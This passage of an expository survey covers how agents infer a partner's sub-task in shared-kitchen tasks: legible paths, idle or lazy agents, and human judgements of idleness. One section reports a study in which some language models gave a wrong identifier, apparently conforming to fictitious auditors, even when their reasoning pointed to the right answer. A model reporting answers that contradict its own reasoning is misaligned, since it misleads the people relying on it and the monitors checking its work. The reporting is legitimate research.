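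In practice both cooks may be adapting, and the balance can shift as they gain experience. Clearing the agent's memory would help measure this in studies like the one with 25 people, where deliveries became more frequent over five episodes. If the delivery rate fell back to its starting level after the reset, the agent's experience of the person would explain the improvement. If it stayed high, the person would have learned to work with the agent.

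## Acting so that others can infer the sub-task

Ben can adapt to Ada sooner if her movements show him early which food she wants. In the salad kitchen, her shortest route to the tomato does this because it begins with a step away from the lettuce. In other kitchens the shortest route reveals much less, and Ada has to decide whether a clearer one is worth the extra steps.

### Legible, predictable and explicable paths

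Suppose Ada starts in a pantry, four steps in front of the middle of the kitchen. Her shortest route to either food is seven steps, four through the main door and then three to the side. A passage on the left of the pantry also leads to the tomato, but takes nine steps.

Researchers use three words for the ways in which such a path can make sense to an observer:

- A *legible* path reveals the goal early to an observer who does not know it. The passage is legible because it would be a very long way round to the lettuce.
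- A *predictable* path is the one an observer expects once they know the goal. If Ben knows that Ada wants the tomato, he expects her to use the main door.
- An *explicable* path fits the observer's idea of how such an agent behaves. If Ada is pushing a trolley that is too wide for the main door, the passage makes sense to Ben, but only if he knows about the trolley.

*Integrating Human Observer Inferences into Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) describes legibility and predictability as the results of opposite inferences. An observer infers the goal from the movement when a path is legible, and the movement from the goal when it is predictable. The two properties can conflict, as they do in the pantry, and *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) confirmed this in experiments.

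Predictability and explicability are harder to separate, and not everyone uses the words in the same way. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, call a plan explicable if it is close to what the observer expects for a known goal, which is nearly what "predictable" means above. They call a plan predictable if its beginning leaves few ways to continue. If two equally short routes lead round a table to the tomato, both are explicable in their sense, but Ben can't predict which one Ada will take until she chooses a side. Conversely, once Ada is well into the passage, Ben can predict the rest of her route even if he has no idea why she went that way.

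### Measuring legibility

Dragan and colleagues' formula compares the cost of the path so far with the cost of the best path to each possible goal:

*P*(*ξ* | *g*) ∝ exp(−*C*(*ξ*) − *C*\*(now → *g*)) / exp(−*C*\*(start → *g*))

Here *ξ* is the path so far, *C*(*ξ*) is its cost, and *C*\* is the cost of the cheapest path between two points. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal. If every step costs 1, the path affects these probabilities only through the extra steps it has added to the journey to each goal. In the original salad kitchen, Ada's first step left adds two steps to the journey to the lettuce and none to the journey to the tomato, so "tomato" again has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88.

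The table shows the probability of "tomato" as Ada leaves the pantry.

| Ada's route | Total steps | After step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main door | 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Passage | 9 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Ben learns nothing from Ada's first step into the passage. She could still turn back and fetch the lettuce in nine steps, so the first step has made both journeys two steps longer. From the second step on, only the journey to the lettuce keeps getting longer. A whole path can be scored by averaging the probability of the true goal over time, with more weight on early moments. Even an unweighted average over the first five steps is 0.87 for the passage and 0.58 for the main door.

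The detour takes Ada two extra steps but lets Ben infer her sub-task three steps sooner. Whether this helps the team depends on how much Ben still has to do. Suppose he waits in the middle of the kitchen, three steps from either food, and sets off once he assigns one of Ada's possible sub-tasks a probability of at least 0.85. If Ada uses the main door, he reaches the lettuce at step 8, one step after she reaches the tomato. If she takes the passage, he reaches the lettuce at step 5, but she doesn't reach the tomato until step 9, so the team finishes one step later. If Ben starts six steps from either food, they have chopped both foods by step 11 when Ada uses the main door and by step 9 when she takes the passage.

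The formula puts no limit on how strange a legible path may be. If Ada first walked ten steps in a circle, this would add ten steps to both journeys and leave the probabilities unchanged. In *Generating Legible Motion*, however, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) restricted how far a robot's movements could depart from what people expected. Exaggerated movements within that limit made the robot's goal clearer to novice users, but movements beyond it confused them and made them less confident that they knew its goal.

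### From movements to decisions

A reaching arm follows a continuous path, but a cook makes a series of decisions. A *policy-legible Markov decision problem*, or PoLMDP, therefore scores each action separately. In place of the usual reward, the agent receives

*r*(*s*, *a*) = exp(*β Q*(*s*, *a*, *τ*)) / Σ exp(*β Q*(*s*, *a*, *τ*′))

where *τ* is the agent's own sub-task and the sum runs over all the possible sub-tasks *τ*′. The softmax used for inference compares different actions for the same sub-task, whereas this formula compares different sub-tasks for the same action. An action earns a high reward if it is much better for the agent's own sub-task than for the others. From the middle of the salad kitchen, with *β* = 1, an Ada who wants the tomato earns 0.88 for stepping left, 0.50 for standing still and 0.12 for stepping right.

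The reward depends only on the current state and action, so the agent does not have to track what the observer has inferred. This makes the problem nearly as easy to solve as an ordinary Markov decision problem, but it can also encourage the wrong behaviour. Standing still in the cell next to the tomato earns Ada 0.98 per step, because waiting there would be a much worse choice if she wanted the lettuce. If her reward stops once she has chopped the tomato, she does better by never chopping it. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it is hard to guarantee that a PoLMDP agent will complete its task.

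Legibility can also apply to habits that have no end point. In *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026), each policy is associated with cells of one colour, and the agent loses reward for actions that are likely under the other policies, so it should avoid cells of the other colours. This is closer to revealing a role than a single sub-task.

All these calculations hold only if the observer is watching. If a wall hides the passage from Ben, Ada's detour adds two steps and he learns nothing from it until she comes out. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) treats legibility, explicability and the predictability of actions as separate objectives for an agent whose observer may miss some of what it does. In one of its mazes, the most legible policy changed with the probability that the observer received each observation.

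### Teams with a legible leader

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, tested whether legible behaviour helps a team work faster. Each team had a leader that knew the order in which the pair had to visit a series of targets, and a follower program that used Bayesian inference to work out the next target from the leader's actions. The leader was either a standard agent, trained only to do the task well, or a PoLMDP agent, trained with the legible reward alongside standard teammates.

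In the foraging task, the pair had to collect six food items from a grid, and neither agent could pick up an item alone. The researchers ran each kind of leader 250 times on each of seven grid sizes, from 5×5 to 20×20. They gave both leaders the same starting positions and order of items. Because of an error in the simulation, they removed one run per leader from each of the two smallest grids and five from the 7×7 grid. In the pursuit task, two hunters had to catch seven fleeing prey, and the researchers ran each leader 200 times on each grid size.

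| Task and grid | Steps to finish, standard leader | Steps to finish, legible leader | Follower's inference with a legible leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 5×5 | 39 | 38 | slightly sooner, but not significantly |
| Foraging, 6×6 and 7×7 | more | significantly fewer | half a step to one step sooner per item |
| Foraging, 8×8 | 55 | 54 | half a step to one step sooner per item |
| Foraging, 10×10 to 20×20 | more | significantly fewer | about 8 to 17 steps sooner per item |
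| Pursuit, 10×10 | 113 | 90 | about 1 to 2.5 steps sooner per prey |
| Pursuit, 15×15 | 135 | 135 | about 1 to 2.5 steps sooner per prey |
| Pursuit, 20×20 | 315 | 315 | no difference (about 41 steps) |

In foraging, a legible leader helped the follower most in the large grids, where an agent has more routes to choose from and a wrong guess can lead far in the wrong direction. The difference in finishing time was not significant in the 5×5 or 8×8 grid. Faria and colleagues' test of the improvement in inference gave *p* = 0.08 for the smallest grid, above the usual threshold of 0.05, although they describe the improvement as significant for every grid size.

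In pursuit, the advantage shrank as the grid grew. In the 15×15 grid, the follower identified the next prey sooner, but the team didn't finish any faster. Faria and colleagues suggest that prey in a large grid have time to cluster while a legible leader makes its intention clear, whereas a standard leader goes straight for its target and gives them less opportunity. Better inference therefore does not guarantee better teamwork, because the time it saves can be lost on the leader's detour.

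The results also depend on the follower. A Bayesian program compares every step with its list of possible targets and never classifies the leader's behaviour as odd. People might learn less from the same detours, especially if the detours exceed the limit that Dragan and Srinivasa found.

### Rewarding every agent for legibility

Faria and colleagues made only the leader legible. In Liu and colleagues' method, Multiagent Active Legibility, every agent receives a bonus for making its goal clearer to the others. Each agent estimates what the others believe about its goal before and after its action:

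*r*′ = *r* + *w* × (*D*(before) − *D*(after))

Here *r* is the ordinary reward, *w* is the weight of the bonus, and *D* measures how far the others' beliefs are from the agent's true goal. One way to calculate *D* is to take minus the natural logarithm of the probability they assign to that goal. With *w* = 1, Ada's first step left in the salad kitchen then earns a bonus of 0.57, and her second earns 0.11. If she stands still next to the tomato, she earns no bonus, because Ben's belief doesn't change. If she steps back to the right, she loses what she had gained, so without discounting she can't profit from walking back and forth.

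Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a leader and a follower who have to meet at one of several exits. The leader's shortest route fits two exits equally well for the first five steps, so the follower trails behind and the pair needs 18 moves. If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the follower can take a shortcut and the pair needs only 16 moves.

They tested the method in a 10×16 maze with four exits, where only the leader knew which exit was the target. Without the bonus, the follower identified the correct exit in less than 70% of episodes and needed nearly half the journey to do it. As the researchers raised the bonus's weight, accuracy rose to almost 100% and the time needed fell by almost half. But the team's reward was highest at a weight of 0.01 and fell sharply at 0.1, probably because the agents put too much effort into showing their intentions at the expense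 of reaching the exit.

The best version of the method scored 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the best of the five existing learning algorithms. That gap overstates the effect of legibility, because the existing algorithms also lacked a component for inferring the leader's goal. In a fairer comparison that kept the inference and removed only the bonus, the bonus raised the success rate of the learning algorithm SARSA only from about 15% to 20%.

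A second test used three agents and six landmarks. The second agent could see only the first, and the third could see only the second, so the third could learn about the target only through the second. The best version of the method again outperformed existing algorithms. But in both tests only one agent received the target at the start, so neither test shows what happens when several agents have private goals and each takes a detour to make its own goal clear.

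### Making a partner reveal its goal

An agent that wants to know its partner's goal can also create a situation in which the partner has to show it. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, a robot looks for *critical decision points*, situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. To find them, it adds up the differences between the goals' predicted actions:

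*M*(*s*, *H*) = Σ *D*(*π*ᵢ(· | *s*, *H*), *π*ⱼ(· | *s*, *H*))

The sum runs over all pairs of goals *i* and *j*. *H* is the history so far, *π*ᵢ gives the probability of each possible next action if the person has goal *i*, and *D* measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. *M* is zero on the way from the pantry to the main door if Ada takes the shortest route, since she would do the same for either food. *M* is 0.58 in the middle of the salad kitchen if *β* = 1 and *D* is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

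The robot plans several actions ahead, favouring those that suit many possible goals and should lead the person to make an informative choice. For instance, if someone also had to fetch the plate, Ben could fetch it. This would help whichever food Ada wants, and she would only have to choose one.

The researchers tested the idea in a kitchen where a robot and a simulated human take turns preparing one of 30 meals. The robot knows the recipes but not which meal the human wants. Many recipes begin the same way, and a salad and a stew share several ingredients. The robot finishes gathering these shared ingredients instead of putting them in a bowl or a pan. The human then has to do something more specific, such as adding kale to the bowl, which points to the salad.

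A meal took 18.7 steps on average if neither partner did anything unnecessary. The table gives the average number of extra steps for four kinds of robot.

| How the robot chose its actions | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Led the human to critical decision points, taking earlier actions into account | 0.70 |
| Tried to learn as much as possible about the goal | 7.02 |
| Looked for critical decision points, ignoring earlier actions | 9.46 |
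| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 |

The new method usually made its first correct prediction of the meal in the first third of the task and its last wrong one around the middle. It needed both parts of its strategy. When the robot chose actions only by how well they suited many goals, it predicted the meal well but avoided the specific actions needed to finish it. When it chose them only by how much it expected them to change its beliefs, it wasted fewer steps but predicted the meal poorly.

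The comparison favours the new method in some respects. It planned four actions ahead, while the researchers' version of Bayesian Delegation planned only two ahead and, unlike the original, had to take turns. The simulated human never made a mistake, changed its mind or waited. The researchers report only two case studies with a physical robot, and a member of their team played the human in both. The new method took one extra step in the first and three in the second, while the others took seven to ten. These results show that the robot can carry out the strategy, but not that ordinary people would respond to it as intended.

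This strategy is also in tension with legibility, because an action that suits many goals reveals little about what the robot itself believes or intends.

The strategy can work even when the other agent does not cooperate. In a game of hide-and-seek, the robot let a hider see it so that the hider would flee towards a place where its possible escape routes diverged. The robot then moved out of view and watched which route the hider took. In all four simulated environments, this robot caught the hider sooner than robots that explored at random or only tried to get closer.

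### Showing people what an agent believes

An agent can also tell a person directly what it has inferred about them. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, studied this in a game where a person had to walk to one of four stations and an AI "fetcher" had to bring the right tool. The fetcher did not know which station the game had assigned to the person. Whenever the person moved away from a station, the fetcher multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and rescaled all the probabilities. It committed to a station once that station's probability exceeded 0.95. In the salad kitchen, Ada's first step left would raise the probability of "tomato" from 0.50 to 0.952, which would be enough for the fetcher to commit.

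One group of participants could always see which stations the fetcher still considered possible. A second could see this by pressing a button, and a third could not see it at all. Everyone played four scenarios three times each. The researchers analysed data from 279 people.

Seeing the fetcher's beliefs did not significantly affect the number of steps (*p* = 0.965), the time taken (*p* = 0.928) or the mental effort people reported (*p* = 0.235). The group averages for steps were closer together than chance alone would usually make them, so the study is unlikely to have narrowly missed a large benefit.

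The evidence that people had a better impression of the collaboration is weaker than the paper's subtitle suggests. Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly either (*p* = 0.11). The claim rests on written answers, which ChatGPT-4o sorted into themes and the first author checked. 36% of the group without the display said the fetcher confused them. Of the group that always saw the display, 49% mentioned deliberately trying to influence what the fetcher did, and half understood that it sometimes waited because it was still unsure. But 45% of those with the button complained that the fetcher was inefficient or unresponsive.

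Amitai and colleagues suggest that the display may have briefly overloaded people at critical moments, or that some people misread it and chose worse routes. The average effort ratings do not indicate overload, though they could miss short spikes.

The design of the game offers a simpler explanation. The display showed people what the fetcher believed about a goal they already knew. It gave the fetcher no new information, so it could help only if people noticed a wrong or uncertain belief and changed how they walked. Many did not need the display to do this, since the fetcher's movements already gave clues about its beliefs. In the group without the display, 40% said they had tried to signal their station as early as possible. Each person also had three attempts at every scenario, so they could learn how the fetcher reacted.

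Legible movement can give a partner information they lack. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, found signs that legible and predictable motion improved performance and people's trust or comfort when they worked with a physical robot. If Ben doesn't know which food Ada wants, her taking a clear route can save him a wasted journey. If she wants the tomato and he is already heading for the lettuce, telling her that he has understood may reassure her, but it doesn't get the salad made sooner.

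## When an idle agent can be understood

A cook who stands still takes no route that a partner could interpret, but her stillness can be informative if the observer knows what might make a cook stop. An idle cook may be unable to help at the moment, or she may never help.

| Reason for standing still | Kitchen case | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a precondition | Ada holds the plate until Ben has chopped the lettuce | She moves as soon as he has chopped it |
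| Yielding a passage | Ada stops at a narrow gap while Ben comes through | She enters the gap after him |
| No free tool | Ada holds a tomato while other cooks are using both knives | She goes to the first knife that becomes free |
| Her part is over | Ada has put the lettuce on a dividing counter, and only Ben can reach the knife | Nothing she could do would speed up the chopping |
| Deadlock with a partner | Ada holds the plate and Ben the chopped lettuce, and each waits for the other to put something down | They both start moving once one of them gives way |
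| A policy that never learned to help | Ben, a trained program, stands in a corner although both foods are unchopped and both knives are free | He does the same in other episodes |
| Work the observer cannot see | Ada has her back to the observer and is mixing a dressing | The dressing appears later |

A cook may also wait to learn something. In *NestRL*, the level 1 agents usually waited until their partner had committed to a salad. If both cooks do this, they deadlock.

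An observer who sees only agents' positions may not be able to tell whether an agent is trying to move or choosing to stay. In the Bayesian Delegation kitchens, a blocked agent stays where it is, so Ada's position doesn't show whether she is pushing forward or letting Ben pass. Agents can also be deadlocked while moving. Wang and colleagues give an example in which two agents trying to get past each other repeatedly step left and right at the same moment, without ever colliding.

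### When standing still is evidence

In the open salad kitchen, the probabilities of "tomato" and "lettuce" stay at 0.50 no matter how long Ada stands still. Her standing still becomes evidence only if the observer considers a hypothesis under which she is more likely to stand still than under the others.

Suppose chopping now takes several steps and Ben is using a third knife at the middle counter. Ada is next to him and may want that knife. If she stays, she expects to have it after one step, so staying has a value of −1. Moving has a value of −3, because she would need one step to leave, one to come back and one more beside the counter to get the knife. With *β* = 1, a cook waiting for the knife stays with probability 0.79, while a cook who wants either food stays with probability 0.24. The observer gives all three hypotheses the same prior.

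| Steps Ada has stood still | "Waiting for the knife" | "Tomato" | "Lettuce" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The observer is now slow to notice when Ada stops waiting. If she steps left after standing still for three time steps, the probability that she is waiting only falls to 0.82, and a second step left lowers it to 0.46. The calculation assumes that her purpose doesn't change, so it treats her first steps towards the tomato as mistakes. An observer who starts again from fresh priors when Ben puts the knife down avoids part of this problem, but not if Ada gives up waiting before then.

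#### The assumed cost of waiting

These probabilities depend heavily on how much the observer thinks Ada minds waiting and walking away. The table shows how they change under other assumptions.

| Assumption | "Waiting" after one still step | After three |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving costs two extra steps, and standing costs as much as walking | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| The same, but standing costs only 60% as much as walking | 0.55 | 0.88 |
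| Leaving costs no time, but each move costs an extra 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Leaving costs nothing | 0.41 | 0.56 |

The 60% figure comes from Ying and colleagues, who used it for waiting in their maze. A lower penalty for waiting makes stillness weaker evidence here, because a cook who wants one of the foods also loses less by pausing and so is more likely to pause.

The last two rows describe a long wait. If Ben will need the knife for some time, Ada could walk about and still be back before he finishes. Standing still is then only one of several sensible actions, so the observer learns little from it. The extra 0.1 is the penalty for moving in Wang and colleagues' kitchens, and it helps the observer only slightly.

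*Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action* (2025) provides some indirect evidence about how people weigh time against effort. Participants in a computer task dragged objects to the closer of two goals even when this required more effort from the pair. If people care more about time than effort when they work together, an observer should not assume that they don't mind standing idle. But the experiments did not measure how long anyone was willing to wait.

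#### One pause, several explanations

Adding hypotheses can also leave the observer with too many explanations. Suppose the observer adds "letting Ben pass" and "my part is over" to the original three, and both predict stillness as strongly as "waiting for the knife". After three still steps, the three explanations that predict stillness each have a probability of 0.33. The observer can be almost certain that Ada has a reason to stand still but can't tell which one, and seeing her stand still for longer won't distinguish between them.

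The surroundings can help explain why an agent is idle. Ada can't be letting Ben pass if he is at the other end of the kitchen. If he puts the knife down and she ignores it, she probably wasn't waiting for it. The observer can often learn more from when she starts to move, and what has just changed, than from the pause itself.

An agent's surroundings can make its stillness informative even without a special hypothesis for waiting. When Ben blocked the only way to the tomato, Ada's staying put raised the probability of "tomato" to 0.67.

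### When an agent's own part is over

Bayesian Delegation leaves out most of the explanations in the first table. Every allocation gives every agent a sub-task, so none describes an agent with nothing to do. The algorithm also rules out sub-tasks that can't start yet, so if Ada holds the plate while Ben chops the lettuce, it can't infer that she is waiting to plate the lettuce. It has to assign her a sub-task that can start now, such as helping Ben chop.

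An agent also can't tell when its own part of a joint sub-task is over. In Wang and colleagues' example, one agent has to pass both a lettuce and a tomato across a dividing counter so that the other can chop them. Once the first agent has put the lettuce on the counter, only its partner can do the rest of that sub-task. But the sub-task counts as finished only when the lettuce reaches the knife, so the first agent remains assigned to it.

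If Ben needs five steps to collect and chop the lettuce, Ada may waste that time when she could be fetching the tomato. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that can tell when its own part is done could also look ahead to sub-tasks that cannot start yet.

An observer using the same model has the same difficulty. Ada can do nothing more for the lettuce, so standing beside the counter is as consistent with the joint sub-task as any other action, and the observer may conclude that she is still working on it. One solution would be to split the sub-task in two, so that Ada's part ends when the lettuce is on the counter and Ben's ends when it is chopped. However, the split depends on the plan. If either cook can carry the lettuce all the way to the knife, there may be no separate parts to finish.

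### Agents that never learned to help

Training can also produce an agent that stands still when there is plenty to do. Sunehag and colleagues called this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017). They found that when a single learner controlled two agents and received one team reward, it sometimes learned to use only one of them. The second agent's early attempts interfered with the first and lowered the reward, so the second agent learned to do nothing.

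Suppose Ada has already learned to make a whole salad alone in 12 steps, so she makes ten in 120 steps. If Ben starts experimenting, he blocks her path and picks up the wrong things, and the pair makes only eight. Two skilled cooks could make 20, but Ben never becomes skilled, because at every early stage of his learning the team does better when he keeps still.

Sunehag and colleagues' solution was to learn a separate value for each agent and add them up:

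*Q*(team) = *Q*(Ada) + *Q*(Ben)

Each agent's value depends only on what that agent has observed and done, so although the reward is shared, Ben's part of the sum can reflect only what his own experience helps to predict. QMIX (2018) replaced the sum with a more flexible combination in which an increase in one agent's value never lowers the team's. COMA, also from 2018, estimates how much better or worse the team did because of an agent's action, compared with the other actions it could have taken if its partners' actions stayed the same.

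With this last comparison, Ben gets no credit for the ten salads Ada makes while he stands in the corner. But his first clumsy attempts still reduce the team's output by two salads, and an accurate method will count that against him. Even with better credit assignment, then, Ben still has to practise until he becomes useful. Extra rewards for helpful actions early in training can encourage this, but they don't guarantee it. In 2025, Mieczkowski and colleagues used such rewards to train agents in Overcooked-AI, and a few pairs still ended up taking no useful actions.

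An observer can tell a lazy agent from a waiting one by checking whether it starts working when the obstacle disappears. An experimenter can also take Ada out of the kitchen. If Ben then makes a salad, he knows how to do the work and was leaving it to her. If he still stands in the corner, he probably never learned how.

### "Loafing" in groups of language models

Psychologists call people's tendency to put in less effort when working in a group *social loafing*. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) looked for something similar in three language models. Each model had to find the correct identifier in a series of log entries by connecting three facts. Every prompt also contained a wrong identifier, presented as a preliminary guess.

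In some prompts, Shehata and Li told the model that one, two, three or five other models would check its answer. When there were two or more auditors, the prompt also said that they had already agreed on the wrong identifier. Shehata and Li counted it as loafing if the model gave that identifier as its final answer. The auditors existed only in the prompt, so no group worked together.

The researchers placed the task in text from three benchmarks. The table shows the fraction of correct answers when the surrounding text came from SWE-bench, a collection of software problems.

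| Model | No auditors | One auditor, no stated view | Two auditors who agree | Five auditors who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

Claude adopted the wrong identifier in at most about one trial in 900 under any condition, so loafing of this kind is not a general property of language models. For the other two models, the results look more like conformity than reduced effort in a crowd. One auditor with no stated view usually made little difference, although GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.25 in one of the other settings. The other large drops came when the prompt claimed that the auditors agreed, and accuracy usually recovered somewhat with larger groups. The experiment had no condition with several auditors who had not agreed, so it can't fully separate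 the effect of their number from the effect of their agreement. The mix of models named as auditors also changed with group size.

The models' written reasoning makes it even less certain that they were "loafing". With two auditors and software text, GPT-5.4 answered correctly in only 23% of trials, but its reasoning scored 3.4 out of 5 for citing the facts that led to the right answer. In many trials, it had apparently done much of the work but reported the wrong identifier.

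In another setting, the same model wrote down almost none of its reasoning, even when there were no auditors and all its answers were correct. An observer who judged its effort by the visible reasoning would have called it idle. Shehata and Li conclude that a monitor can't tell missing work from work the model didn't write down without a baseline from the same kind of task in the absence of social pressure.

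### How people judge an idle partner

If one cook is using the only knife, a second cook may be right to stay out of the way. Mieczkowski, Turner and colleagues (2025, *People evaluate idle collaborators based on their impact on task efficiency*) asked whether people take this into account. In four experiments with 1,124 people in total, participants saw pictures of a group with a shared job and read that one member, coloured red, did nothing while everyone else worked.

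In the first experiment, 286 people rated the behaviour of a red guest at a dinner party who stayed at the table while the others washed dishes or prepared carrots for a salad. The scale ran from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). The researchers varied the group size (two, four or six people) and the workload (one, four or eight plates or carrots). The second experiment also varied the number of sinks or cutting boards (one or six).

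In the kitchen, people might excuse a guest for not helping if the guest would only have crowded the others. The fourth experiment therefore used a different setting, in which students had to type up 1, 10 or 100 flashcards with two or six computers, and the pictures did not show where anyone was. The table gives the estimated change in the rating when one feature differed from its middle level, or when there were more tools.

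| Change | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest group instead of four people | −1.01 | −1.30 | −2.41 |
| Six people instead of four | +0.57 | +0.62 | +0.72 |
| Lowest workload instead of medium | +1.00 | +1.43 | +2.27 |
| Highest workload instead of medium | −0.31 | −0.23 | −1.16 |
| More tools | not varied | −0.73 | −1.45 |

People were more lenient toward an idle agent when there was little to do, when many others were already helping, or when there were few tools to share. The number of tools mattered less when the workload was low, which makes sense because extra sinks don't help when there is only one plate to wash.

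The third experiment tested whether these judgements depended on how much time help would have saved. Another 284 people saw the same kinds of dinner-party scenes as in the first experiment and estimated how much faster the group would have finished with the red guest's help. Across the nine combinations of group size and workload, their average estimates correlated at −0.98 with the acceptability ratings. People therefore found idleness most acceptable when others thought help would have saved the least time.

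Mieczkowski and colleagues predicted the ratings with the version of Amdahl's Law that later helped them predict specialisation in Overcooked-AI. Suppose carrying plates and washing them each take half the time, and only the carrying can be shared because there is one sink. Adding a second helper then makes the job 1.33 times as fast, but adding a sixth makes it only 1.09 times as fast. With six sinks, these figures rise to 2 and 1.2. The researchers multiplied the speed-up by the workload and predicted that idleness would be less acceptable when the result was higher.

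This model's ranking of the situations matched people's judgements more closely than simpler rules based only on group size or workload. Its rank correlation with those judgements was 0.83 in the first experiment and 0.98 in the fourth, where workload alone reached 0.95. But the differences between models were not statistically significant, because each comparison used only 9 or 18 averages. The separate effects of group size, workload and tools are stronger evidence that people consider all three.

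An earlier paper, *Many Hands Don't Always Make Light Work* (Mieczkowski, Turner and colleagues, 2024), reported only the first experiment. It has the same 286 participants and results, so it doesn't add independent evidence. It does discuss a pattern that the speed-up model can't explain. Even with one plate, people judged idleness more harshly in a group of two than in a larger group. The researchers suggest that participants may have imagined what would happen if nobody stood up, an outcome that is more likely when there are only two people. They also mention that cultures differ in whether they expect a guest to help.

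Participants in these experiments were never asked what they thought the idle person was doing. They knew that the red guest would stay seated for the whole job, and they rated either how acceptable this was or how much time help would have saved. Someone might find it acceptable for Ada to sit while Ben uses the only knife, whether they think she is waiting for her turn or resting. The results may still be useful for inference. Even a conscientious cook might stand still if helping would save no time, so her stillness should then count less as evidence that she is unwilling. No one has tested whether observers reason this way.

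### Blame when the cause is out of sight

An observer can consider Ada's circumstances only if it can see them. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 60% chance that she is about to fetch one of the foods, a 30% chance that she is waiting for a knife and a 10% chance that she is unwilling to help. A cook who is unwilling to help is as likely to stand still as one who is waiting. After Ada stands still for three steps, the observer thinks there is a 72% chance that she is waiting and only a 24% chance that she is unwilling.

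Now suppose a wall hides the knives and it doesn't occur to the observer that Ada might be waiting for one. After the same three steps, the probability that she is unwilling rises to 0.85. Ada's behaviour hasn't changed, but the observer has left out the best explanation for it, and most of that explanation's probability has gone to the hypothesis that she is unwilling.

Psychologists have found that people similarly tend to explain behaviour by someone's character or effort and give too little weight to the situation, which is called *correspondence bias*. *Who Gets Blamed for the Blackout?* (Hasan and Hasan, 2026) summarises two studies of this bias in teams whose members work in different places. In 2001, Cramton found that such teams had trouble interpreting silence and tended to treat delays as personal failings. In an experiment published in 2007, Cramton and colleagues found that observers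 blamed a remote partner more for poor performance when they couldn't see the partner's situation than when they could.

Hasan and Hasan studied what happens when a client hears nothing from a freelancer. They analysed interviews with 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh, who described 65 occasions or recurring patterns in which a power cut, an internet failure, an illness or something similar had interrupted their work. Of these, 44 caused no lasting harm. In 17 of the other 21, the harm came through the client, who left or hired someone else in 15 cases and gave a bad rating in two.

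Some of the clearest cases come from July 2024, when the Bangladeshi government shut down the internet. One web designer lost five clients and kept two, both of whom had seen news of the shutdown on the BBC. A graphic designer lost his foreign clients but kept two or three in Bangladesh whom he could reach by phone. Clients who knew why the designers had gone silent were apparently more willing to wait.

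This is weaker evidence of misplaced blame than Cramton and colleagues' experiment, because Hasan and Hasan interviewed only the freelancers. A client who hires someone else after half an hour without a reply may think the first freelancer is unreliable, or may just need the work done quickly. The web designer recalled that the five clients who left "just said sorry", which doesn't sound much like blame. The bad ratings are closer to a judgement of character. One freelancer who lost contact just before a deadline suspected, but did not know, that his client thought he was lying.

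The ratings also show how a mistaken inference can outlast the situation that caused it. A platform stores a low rating but not the power cut that led to it, so later clients see evidence of unreliability and have no reason to consider another explanation. Something similar could happen in the salad kitchen if Ben remembered only that Ada had stood still during three salads out of ten. To use this record fairly as a prior, he would also need to know whether a knife had been free each time.

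People may misread a machine's pauses in the same way. In Amitai and colleagues' tool-fetching game, some participants understood that the fetcher sometimes waited because it was unsure, while others complained that it was inefficient or unresponsive. But the researchers did not directly test how people interpreted each pause. A fairer test would show people identical pauses, with and without the cause visible, and ask what the machine was doing.

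## Behaviour that no listed sub-task explains

Suppose Ada is wiping a stretch of counter just left of the middle of the salad kitchen. She steps left twice, then right and back left three times, ending two steps left of where she started. The observer's list contains only "tomato" and "lettuce". The table shows the usual calculation for these eight moves, with *β* = 1 and equal priors. For comparison, it includes a cook who chooses at random between left, right and staying put.

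| Hypothesis | Probability of the eight moves | Probability of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| "Tomato" | 0.000095 | 0.98 |
| "Lettuce" | 0.0000017 | 0.02 |
| Random moves | 0.000152 | not on the list |

Both listed hypotheses fit worse than random movement, but Bayes' rule compares them only with each other, and their probabilities must add up to 1. The observer is therefore as sure of "tomato" as if Ada had walked two steps straight towards it. If Ben trusts this result, he chops the lettuce and waits for a tomato that nobody is fetching.

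Every method that chooses from a fixed list has to choose a listed option even when none of them explains the behaviour. A method that uses a library of partner types can give a high probability to the wrong type, and Bayesian Delegation has to assign every agent a sub-task. A trained classifier whose outputs add up to 1 has to divide all the probability among the listed sub-tasks.

### Leaving room for other explanations

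The observer can add a "none of these" hypothesis, under which Ada moves at random. If its initial probability is 0.10, it rises to 0.26 after her eight moves, and "tomato" falls to 0.73. If she continues in the same way, "none of these" briefly becomes more probable than "tomato" after the ninth move, and stays more probable from the eleventh. Its probability rises slowly because a random policy doesn't predict any particular behaviour well.

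A habitual policy can make the probability of "none of these" rise faster. If "none of these" instead describes a cook who reverses her previous move 80% of the time, its probability is 0.95 after the same eight moves. However, this habit was chosen to match what Ada was doing, and other habits are hard to distinguish from real work. If the observer allows for a cook who steps left 80% of the time for no reason, a straight walk to the tomato raises the probability of that habit from 0.10 to 0.28.

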